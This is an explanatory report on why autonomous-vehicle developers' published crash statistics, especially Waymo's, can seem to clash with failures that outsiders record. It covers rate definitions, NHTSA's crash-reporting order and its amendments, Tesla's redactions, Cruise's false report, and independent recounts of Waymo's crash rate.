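# Reconciling AI developers' safety statistics with failures recorded by outsiders

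## What a safety statistic says and what an observed failure says

Companies that build AI systems publish figures on how safe those systems are, mostly from data that only they hold. Police officers, school districts, journalists, insurers and researchers record failures of the same systems in ordinary use, and the two kinds of evidence often seem to conflict. Automated driving has the best-documented cases. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. But FOX 7 Austin reported in *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* that the school district in Austin, Texas, has videos of Waymo cars illegally passing its school buses 19 times.

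A safety statistic can be accurate even when outsiders observe failures. Separating developer claims from field evidence helps explain how. A developer claim is a safety figure or statement that a system's maker or operator publishes, while field evidence consists of failures or measurements that people outside the company record in real use.

### The parts of a rate

A crash rate is a count of events divided by an amount of use. A comparison takes two such rates and expresses the gap as a share of the benchmark:

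difference = (system's rate − benchmark rate) ÷ benchmark rate

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, which gives the 82% reduction ((0.67 − 3.77) ÷ 3.77). Each of these numbers depends on several choices. To illustrate them, suppose a company's driverless taxis cover 10 million miles in one city in a year.

The event definition is the rule for which occurrences count as failures. Say a company's taxis touch something 40 times in 10 million miles. Ten of the contacts are police-reportable, meaning a reasonable person would have reported them to the police, and four injure someone. The company can truthfully publish a rate of 4, 1 or 0.4 failures per million miles, depending on which definition it uses.

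The count includes only qualifying events that somebody noticed and logged. If a cyclist feels fine at the scene, sees a doctor the next day and never contacts the company, the company will count four injury crashes when there were five.

Exposure, the denominator of a failure rate, is the amount of use in which the failure could have happened. Suppose the taxis also illegally passed stopped school buses 20 times in 10 million miles. That is 2 times per million miles, which sounds rare. But if they came upon a stopped bus only 2,000 times all year, they failed in 1 of 100 encounters.

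A low crash count is also stronger evidence when it covers more miles. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse in the Atlanta area, meaning it had none in 8.6 million miles. At the human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles, about 1.9 such crashes would be expected, and chance alone would produce zero about 15% of the time. Across all of Waymo's cities, the reduction is 95%, with 55 fewer crashes than expected at the human benchmark, and chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large.

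The comparator is the group or system against which someone judges the rate. If all the city's drivers together have 2 injury crashes per million miles, the invented taxis, at 0.4, have 80% fewer per mile. If sober and attentive drivers have 0.8, also an invented figure, the taxis have 50% fewer. Waymo compares itself with all human drivers in its areas because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. It notes that nobody publishes the mileage needed for a comparison with human taxi drivers.

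The units must also match. In an example of Waymo's, two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles. The human rate per 100 miles is 0.5 if the analyst counts crashes and 1 if the analyst counts crashed vehicles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles therefore looks either twice as bad as the humans or equally good, depending on which human rate is used. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations by researchers from industry, insurance and universities, puts the difference between the two human rates at a factor of 1.8 nationally.

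The operating domain is the set of roads, places, weather and conditions in which a system's developer means it to work. If the invented taxis keep to dry surface streets, their 0.4 is no evidence about snow or highways. (Waymo's published comparison likewise leaves out freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow.)

Period is the time that the count and the exposure cover. Comparing a July-to-September rate for the taxis with a full-year rate for humans leaves winter out of the taxi rate only. The software version matters because an update can change how every car in the fleet drives. Suppose three of the four injury crashes came in the first 2 million miles, and then the company replaced the software. The old version had 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has 0.125, so the published 0.4 matches neither version's rate. Waymo pools nearly all its driverless miles to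 date, giving the sound reason that smaller subsets have less statistical power. Pooling could still hide a bad recent release in a long good record, though this is less likely because recent miles make up a growing part of the total.

### What each side can see

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order 2021-01 (the General Order). The General Order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, published alongside the data, explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. An outsider with the federal file can therefore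 count crashes but usually cannot calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that only a few operators publish their mileage. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain.

Developers can also miss failures. In early 2024, two Ford cars in hands-free driver-assistance mode struck stationary vehicles in separate crashes, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that Ford's data link did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. Consumer Reports recounts in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that Ford learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later and of the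 other from the investigators after a month. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of driver-assistance crashes probably misses some. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one with poor telemetry because it learns of more of them.

Driverless cars carry many sensors, so the companies that run them know a lot about their own collisions, but they don't always report them in a form outsiders can use. Jang had a language model read the crash narratives that companies write for the regulator and compared the results with the tick-box fields in the same reports. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes where an airbag deployed, the narrative didn't mention the airbag. Companies also code the same situation differently. For a car with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, whereas its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator.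 A researcher who selects "None" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company.

### How a claim and a failure can relate

When a developer claim and a piece of field evidence seem to clash, the relation between them may be any of these:

1. A real contradiction: the same events, exposure and conditions, with statements that cannot both be true.
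2. Answers to different questions.
3. The same facts under different definitions.
4. A true average that hides a subgroup in which the system does badly.
5. Error or concealment, by the developer or by the outsider.

A real contradiction is the last of these conclusions to draw, because the failure must first match every part of the rate. The Austin videos do not contradict Waymo's injury rate. For instance, the NTSB recorded no crash in the passing of January 12, 2026, so a crash statistic could not include it.

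Disagreements among researchers can be resolved the same way. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared accidents in matched conditions and found them 1.98 times as frequent for automated vehicles when turning. Jang found that collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The earlier study estimated the odds of an accident in given circumstances, and its data included driver-assistance cars. Jang measured the mix of crash types among crashes that had already happened. If a fleet halves all its other crashes but has as many turning crashes as before, turning crashes become a larger share of the total even though their number hasn't changed. Jang does not try to reconcile the two results case by case, so they may still conflict.

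The definition of a severe crash can change a safety comparison more than one would expect. Many crash studies treat a tow as a sign of severity, but driverless fleets tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage. The federal file has 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did. When Jang counted any tow as severe, backing crashes appeared to make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only the other party's tow in the same crashes, no backing crashes remained in the severe group, and the share for sideswipes fell from 2.2 times the human share to 0.34 times.

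Waymo's 82% average combines a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections with a 48% reduction in front-to-rear ones. Both beat the benchmark, but the gap between them shows that one average can cover very different results. Performance in a category as narrow as encounters with school buses could be very poor without noticeably changing the average. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that driving past a stopped school bus is a safety incident even when nobody gets hurt, and that a case for safety has to address such "risk hot-spots" as well as the net figure.

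Error and concealment occur on both sides. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, then dragged the person more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to providing a false record and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. On the day of the report, employees gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging, but Cruise did not correct the omission in another report ten days after the crash. An outsider erred in the opposite direction in 2021, after a Tesla crash near Houston killed two men. A local constable said investigators were "100-percent certain" that nobody had been in the driver's seat, according to Carscoops. The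 NTSB found that there had been a driver, who apparently moved to the back after the impact, and that Tesla's Autopilot could not have been in use on a street without lane lines, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Compliance data read as a comparison

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people read data gathered for monitoring or legal compliance as though it were designed to compare systems. This misreading is a recurring source of these disputes. A regulator's records can contain everything they should and still be useless for ranking companies. The paper's plainest example is California's disengagement reports, which list each time a car left automated mode during road tests. The state's motor vehicle department describes them as records of each permit holder's own activity. Companies choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies,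 so differences in disengagements per mile reflect those choices as well as the cars' performance.

Lin and colleagues sort the failures into four kinds of mismatch. In a construct mismatch, the thing measured is not the capability that the claim is about. For example, a low number of disengagements does not show that a car drives safely unless someone has established the link. An exposure mismatch arises when people compare event counts without a common denominator, so that the busiest fleet looks the most dangerous. A domain mismatch arises when people apply a result beyond the places and conditions that produced it. The last mismatch, capture and governance, concerns who decides which events to log and how to classify them, and who may see the records. Lin and colleagues see no clean solution to this one, since the party with the best data often has a stake in the result. They propose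 an "evaluation contract" that states such assumptions before anyone draws a comparison.

Of the four, construct and exposure mismatches account for most of the cases listed above in which the two sides answer different questions, including the turning-crash dispute. Capture accounts for clashing definitions, including those involving tows, and for crashes like Ford's, which the company learned of only late and from outsiders.

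The hidden subgroup fits less well under domain mismatch. A mismatch involves conditions that the data never covered, whereas a subgroup with poor performance lies inside the domain, and the average over that domain may be correct. One could stretch the category to include such subgroups, because Lin and colleagues ask which users and conditions the performance measurement covered, but a developer could meet all four requirements and still publish only the mean. The scheme also has no clear place for software versions.

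The four mismatches do not cover concealment. Cruise had video of the dragging and knew what its report omitted, so the problem was more one of honesty than of measurement. They also do not cover plain errors of fact, such as the constable's. A real contradiction is, by definition, what remains when none of the four applies, which suggests ruling out all four before accusing anyone of a falsehood. The position paper by Lin and colleagues reports no safety rates of its own, so it does not show how often a contradiction would remain.

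Some disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the numbers. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) holds that acceptable safety requires more than having a lower net risk than a human driver, and names risk transfer and negligence among the complications. For example, a fleet might halve total injuries but shift some of the remaining ones from passengers to pedestrians, and people could object to that shift. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov (2026) objects that robotaxis keep moving after they hit people and keep passing school buses. Bauranov is troubled less by accidents happening than by the same ones recurring, a concern that a lower crash rate does not answer.

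## How the US crash-reporting order works

Outsiders can use the federal crash data to count crashes but seldom to calculate a crash rate, and companies can withhold parts of their reports from the public. Both limits are related to the purpose of the General Order, which NHTSA wrote to find defective vehicles. A prompt report of one serious crash can be more useful for finding defects than a complete set of statistics.

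### From the crash to the public file

The order's legal basis is 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), a clause of the federal vehicle safety law that lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA first used it this way in June 2021, when it served the General Order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company must report once NHTSA serves it with the order. The list now has 106 companies, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. Owners and drivers do not have to report anything.

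NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on June 16, 2025, sets the current rules. They cover crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact or during the crash. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The 30-second window means the rules include many crashes in which the driver took over shortly before impact. NHTSA chose a long window because handovers take time and drivers may be confused about whether they or the car are in control.

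The order defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a driverless taxi brakes hard and the two cars behind it collide, the taxi's operator may have to report the collision.

How soon a report is due depends on severity. A company has five calendar days from learning of a crash if:

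- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- a vehicle needed a tow, but only if the reporting company's car had an automated driving system.

For automated driving systems, companies must also report less serious crashes with property damage every month, by the 15th of the following month. They must report a crash if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report it only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or was the one that struck something. The monthly requirement does not cover Level 2 cars.

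Suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist on March 3, and the cyclist gets up and rides away. The operator sees the crash on camera that evening and must report it by March 8, even if nobody seems hurt, because the taxi hit a cyclist. On April 20 a lawyer writes that the cyclist had broken a wrist. That changes the "highest severity alleged", one of nine items on the form that must be updated if they change, so the operator must file an update by May 15. If the same taxi scrapes a bollard on March 5, causing $300 of damage, the report is due on April 15. If another driver bumps the taxi at a red light on March 6, causing $600 of damage, the operator doesn't have to report it.

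Companies file reports on a web form. NHTSA removes personal information and whatever the companies claim as confidential, then publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets. The public version gives the month of a crash but not the day. NHTSA adds identifiers that link several reports of one crash, but otherwise reproduces what the companies entered, including their mistakes. Under earlier versions of the order, some companies labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the labels. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

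### How a company learns of a crash

The deadlines run from the day a company has "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's phone call is enough. NHTSA made the term this broad to get reports while the evidence is fresh. After its first report, a company must pass on any new information it receives, but it doesn't have to look for more.

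This matters little for a robotaxi fleet, because the operator owns the cars, usually has good data links to them, and has to send somebody to fetch a car that can't drive on. But the owner of a private car may never contact the manufacturer. The manufacturer also needs to learn both that the car crashed and that driver assistance was on in the 30 seconds before, and some cars transmit neither. A customer may complain about an air bag without mentioning driver assistance. NHTSA accepts that some Level 2 crashes are missing from its file for these reasons and warns against treating it as a representative sample.

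Consumer Reports (2026) calls the dependence on notice a significant weakness. It cites Ford, which learned late of two fatal crashes even though it was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system. Consumer Reports proposes that any manufacturer technically able to receive such data should be required to identify and report crashes. NHTSA rejected this proposal in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its reply to public comments on the order. The agency pointed out that notice already includes information from "any" source, not just the car's data link. This doesn't meet the objection, because even a broad definition of notice covers only information that reaches a manufacturer, and Consumer Reports is worried about crash data that a manufacturer has chosen not to collect.

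### What changed between 2021 and 2025

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved filing to a new website. The other two changed what companies must report and when.

| | June 2021 | May 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | One day, with an update on day ten | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days |
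| Air bag or tow, nothing worse | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days | Five days |
| Level 2 crash with a tow only | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Lesser crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved or the car struck something |
| Two companies responsible for the same car | Both report | Both report | One reports, unless the other has materially different information |
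| Month without a crash | Company files a report saying so | Company files a report saying so | No report |

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) classed a crash as urgent if a vulnerable road user was "involved", which included someone who had allegedly helped to cause it without being touched. Since 2025, a crash is urgent on this ground only if a vehicle struck that person. If a driverless car swerves around a cyclist and hits a pole, with no injury, air bag deployment or tow, the crash now requires a monthly report instead of an urgent one.

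These changes affect comparisons of crash counts over time. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of another vehicle hitting an automated car, with less than $1,000 of damage and no serious consequences. Such a crash had to be reported under the 2023 version of the order but not the 2025 version. A fleet with many such crashes could therefore report fewer after June 2025 without driving any better. The same applies to Level 2 crashes that ended only in a tow.

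NHTSA explains its reasons in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, because NHTSA couldn't always tell that a second report was about a crash it already knew about. NHTSA set the $1,000 threshold to filter out crashes in which somebody else hit a stationary automated car. After thousands of reports, it considers fender benders less likely to lead to an investigation.

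NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39% from 31,319 hours under the previous version of the order. It assumes 9,574 filings a year at about two hours each, and estimates the labor cost at about $2.4 million.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, says this estimate is far too low. Manufacturers have to review every crash they hear of to decide whether it is reportable, and the alliance is right that none of the seven components of NHTSA's estimate covers this screening. From 2018 to 2022 the industry sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate early-warning rule, which gives a rough idea of how many crashes need checking. The alliance offers no estimate of its own, but even if screening made the true cost ten times as high, the total would be about $24 million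 a year, spread over some 110 companies.

The alliance accepts data collection but objects to the order in its current form. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 reports because the driver remains in control and the agency has other sources of information on defects. If NHTSA keeps them, the alliance wants to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with a United Nations regulation used in Europe. It also argues that Level 2 features are now available in roughly half of new cars, and that a reporting system on this scale should go through formal rulemaking. NHTSA refused to drop Level 2 reports because they have informed many investigations. It kept the 30-second window partly so that trends would remain comparable with earlier years, though it evidently gave comparability less weight when it changed the damage threshold.

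Consumer Reports has the opposite complaint, that too few crashes are reported. Its *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the survival of the order, which a Trump transition team had reportedly recommended abolishing, but objected to the end of tow-only reports for Level 2 cars. It also said that many companies "drastically underreported" crashes and that the amendment did nothing about it. This criticism is largely separate from NHTSA's savings, which concern the cost of the reports that companies do file.

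### The extension and the planned rule

The third amendment, issued in April 2025, expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the information. Federal law does not require anyone to respond to such a request unless it has a valid OMB approval number. OMB last gave a three-year approval on March 6, 2023. NHTSA opened a new request for comment on March 4, 2026, two days before the three years ended.

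NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the extension but requested changes. AAMVA, the association of state and provincial motor vehicle administrators, supported the extension in draft comments that describe the order as the only mechanism of its kind in operation. On May 26, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order unchanged and ask OMB for three more years. The announcement allowed another 30 days for comments to OMB, and it is unclear whether OMB has since approved the request.

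NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, written while the 2023 version was in force, expected a proposal that November. In May 2026 NHTSA still described the rule as planned and had not published a proposal. A permanent regulation would not lapse every three years, and it would give the carmakers the formal rulemaking they have asked for.

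NHTSA is also planning a separate rule on what automated cars must be able to do, rather than what companies must disclose after a crash. In July 2026 the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for tests of how the cars behave on the road, which the agency hopes to finalize before the end of President Trump's term. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the plans are a response to incidents at construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes.

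### Miles and failures without a crash

Several commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the reports. NHTSA declined, calling the order an early-warning mechanism that is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It said that requiring mileage would change the program's focus and increase the reporting burden, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

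The argument about burden is weak for robotaxis, because operators know how far their fleets drive and Waymo already publishes its mileage. Reporting one number a month would add little to forms that take two hours each. The argument is stronger for Level 2 cars, because the useful figure is miles driven with the system on, which some manufacturers cannot collect. NHTSA's point about purpose is more serious. An investigator can start looking into why a car hit a fire truck without knowing the fleet's mileage, but checking a company's claim to be safer than human drivers requires the mileage.

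The order also leaves out most failures that do not end in a crash. A car that passes a stopped school bus, blocks an ambulance or stops in a junction does not trigger a report unless an impact follows. NHTSA rejected a proposal to include near misses because of the extra burden. It can still investigate these failures if it learns of them from consumer complaints or news reports, but they do not appear in the public file.

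California has taken another approach with its disengagement reports, which cover cases where a test car left automated mode because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports, which are a poor basis for ranking companies, with reports on system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. These events are closer to what bothers other road users, and hard braking, at least, can be measured physically. But state rules like these are in tension with federal policy. NHTSA wants national requirements to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws, and the carmakers' alliance wants a national system that would prohibit separate state and local reporting.

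### Blank narratives

In a report's narrative, the company describes what happened in its own words. The company may claim the narrative, the software version and the operating-domain field as confidential business information. To do so, it ticks a box, puts brackets around the sensitive text and sends NHTSA a letter of justification. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow, but it withholds the text until its chief counsel decides, so a pending claim keeps the text from the public just as an accepted one does.

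For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to black out every crash narrative, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In May 2026 it released all 17. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though a few were worrying. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes that apparently happened while a remote operator was driving the car. The redactions had hidden facts that favored Tesla as well as facts that raise questions about it. Without the narratives, readers could not tell whether the software, a remote driver or somebody else was at fault in a crash.

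Electrek found that the narrative was blacked out in 99.9% of Tesla's driver-assistance crash reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none. This suggests that companies can describe a crash without revealing trade secrets. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the account of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

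NHTSA says it can get mileage and other details during an investigation, but companies can ask it to keep their answers confidential. In December 2025, the agency asked Tesla for data on 22 incidents reported under the order. Tesla sent its answer with a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), which asked NHTSA to keep the marked material from the public. Outsiders may therefore never be able to use what the regulator learns from its follow-up questions to check a company's figures.

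Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these gaps with NHTSA on June 16, 2026, after a Reuters investigation of Tesla's published safety statistics. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they urged the agency to require reporting of mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles. Their five questions about Tesla included whether NHTSA had independently evaluated the company's figures and why it let Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes.

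That last question overstated the case. The order allows redaction of only three items, and Tesla had made its robotaxi narratives public the month before. The senators had a stronger case for their main point, that a company can comply fully with the order and still publish safety figures that nobody outside can check. NHTSA had in effect answered their request for mileage three weeks earlier by rejecting the same idea from commenters. The senators set a July 6 deadline for a written reply. Kirkham added a comment from NHTSA to the Reuters story, *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data*, on the day of the letter, but no written reply to the senators appears to be public.

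### The Cruise reports of October 2023

A company can also omit information from a report, which, unlike redaction, leaves no visible gap. Cruise did this after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. Another driver had knocked the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran over the person and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road with the person still underneath.

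The 2023 version of the order was in force, so Cruise had to send NHTSA a report within a day and an update on the tenth day. Cruise left the dragging out of both. The omission mattered because the order exists to find faults in the driving system. Any driver might have failed to avoid a person thrown in front of the car, but driving off with someone underneath pointed to such a fault.

NHTSA had Cruise's video from the first day, so it did not have to rely on the written account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, after a meeting at which Cruise had shown only the footage up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this and said it had played the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

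The fines came later and were small for a company of that size. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500. It also agreed to pay $500,000 in the federal criminal case under a deal that deferred prosecution. NHTSA's penalty equals the maximum fine for a single violation lasting 57 days, at the rate then in force of $26,315 a day. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could no longer run driverless cars in its home city. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

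Regulators discovered Cruise's omission from a video, not from the company's written reports. Without the video, they would have needed a witness, a police report or the pedestrian's own account. Cruise's eventual punishment therefore doesn't prove that the reporting system works, although it is sometimes taken as proof. NHTSA says it compares company reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. In 2026 it rejected suggestions for independent verification of every report, saying this would delay urgent information and add to the burden.

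The dragging would also have been hard to spot in the rest of the form, which mostly covers the circumstances of the crash, the damage and the injuries. What a car did after the impact belongs in the narrative, which a company could ask to keep confidential in 2023 and still can. The 2025 amendment also abolished the tenth-day update. A company that knows all the facts when it first files has no new information to add later, so its only remaining duty is to correct any error it finds in its report.

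## Counting the events: the dispute over Waymo's crash rate

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and lists the federal crash reports behind its safety figures, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rate. Those who have done so disagree more about which reported crashes to count and which human crashes to compare them with than about what happened on the road. Depending on those choices, the same reports can produce a crash rate several times higher or several times lower than that of human drivers.

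### How Waymo counts

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, covers the first 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver. The researchers sorted the crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with a human benchmark. Waymo uses the same method for the figures on its website, which now cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

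Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it files under the General Order. It counts a crash as an injury crash if the report lists an alleged injury to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a legal parking space, because police databases don't count such vehicles as crashed. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash only if the officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury.

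The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human rate toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because people don't report all their crashes to the police.

The second adjustment accounts for crashes that go unreported. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so correcting for them means dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles would be about 2.56, and its reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Some correction is clearly right, but this one applies a national estimate to a handful of cities. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places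 and that a confidence interval for it is hard to calculate.

Airbag deployments provide a check that doesn't depend on the correction. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed occurred 0.29 times per million miles for Waymo's cars, against 1.61 for human drivers, again 82% fewer. Waymo left this benchmark uncorrected because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported, but any correction would widen the gap.

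For minor crashes, the correction for unreported crashes is so large that it largely determines the result of the comparison. Waymo's page attributes two figures to the same NHTSA study, 60% and 69.7%, for the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported. One is presumably a mistake, but the choice matters because the first would multiply the police count by 2.5 and the second by 3.3.

### Cummings's objections

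Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, has published a comparison that is less favorable to Waymo. The company replied that the comparison used mismatched reporting thresholds and miscalculated rates. Both mistakes are easy to make with these data.

The thresholds differ because, until June 2025, the General Order covered contacts that did only trivial damage. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers usually don't report contact that light to the police. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with human crashes in police files therefore counts Waymo's minor scrapes but leaves out most of those involving human drivers.

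Waymo's crash rate is comparable with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. Police records for the whole country in 2022 give 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 crashes. Summary statistics often list crashes, so an analyst in a hurry can easily use the lower figure by mistake.

Waymo's cars can ask remote workers for help. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes another objection from Cummings, that a safety claim needs information on this "human babysitting". Waymo answered that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had audited the program and found that it followed industry best practice. Such an audit doesn't show outsiders how often a remote worker prevents a crash. The objection doesn't invalidate the crash rate, because the rate measures the cars together with whatever help they get, but it limits what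 anyone can infer about the software alone or about a future fleet with fewer helpers per car.

### The insurance institute's recount

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by auto insurers, finished its own count in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 General Order records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company with highly automated cars. Many were duplicates, since General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, each reported the same Cruise crashes. Merging the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also removed two with narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

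The three authors coded each crash narrative by hand, asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They counted a deployed airbag as a yes. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene suggested, by itself, a no. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the 736.

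This method accounts for human under-reporting by reducing the automated cars' count to the crashes that people would report, whereas Waymo's method raises the human count to include crashes that people don't report.

Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the 159 remaining crashes over 49.96 million miles in four cities, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

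The result depends heavily on which crashes the authors counted. Their sample of 736 includes 372 driverless Waymo crashes. Counting all of them gives about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the authors were sure about gives 0.5, which is 88% less than the human rate. The authors included the uncertain crashes to avoid making the automated cars look safer than they are. Comparing the 7.4 with the national figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles makes both of the mistakes that Waymo warns about, and its cars then seem to crash four times as often as people do.

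Even careful readers can lose track of so many exclusions. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that the researchers discarded roughly 25% of crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were too minor to involve the police. That figure covers only the middle step, and 9% of the original 1,692 records remained after the last one.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the study independent, and in the most important respects it is. IIHS funded the work, based the human crash rate on state police files and federal mileage estimates, and judged every crash itself. But Teoh and Kidd took Waymo's mileage from Kusano and colleagues, because no one else publishes it, and the crash narratives came from the companies, nearly all with some redactions. They had also written the RAVE Checklist with Waymo researchers. Waymo said that the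 study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses", according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The study does confirm Waymo's method of counting crashes, but it could not verify the mileage.

A modest error in the mileage would not change the conclusion, however. The 64 crashes would match the human rate only if Waymo's cars had driven about 16 million miles, less than a third of what the company reported.

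### Two crashes in Austin

The results appear to vary more by city than the total suggests. The intervals below are exact Poisson intervals calculated from the crash counts and mileage that Teoh and colleagues publish.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million | 95% interval | Human rate per million | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 0.75 to 1.56 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
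| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 1.01 to 2.30 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 0.43 to 2.53 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
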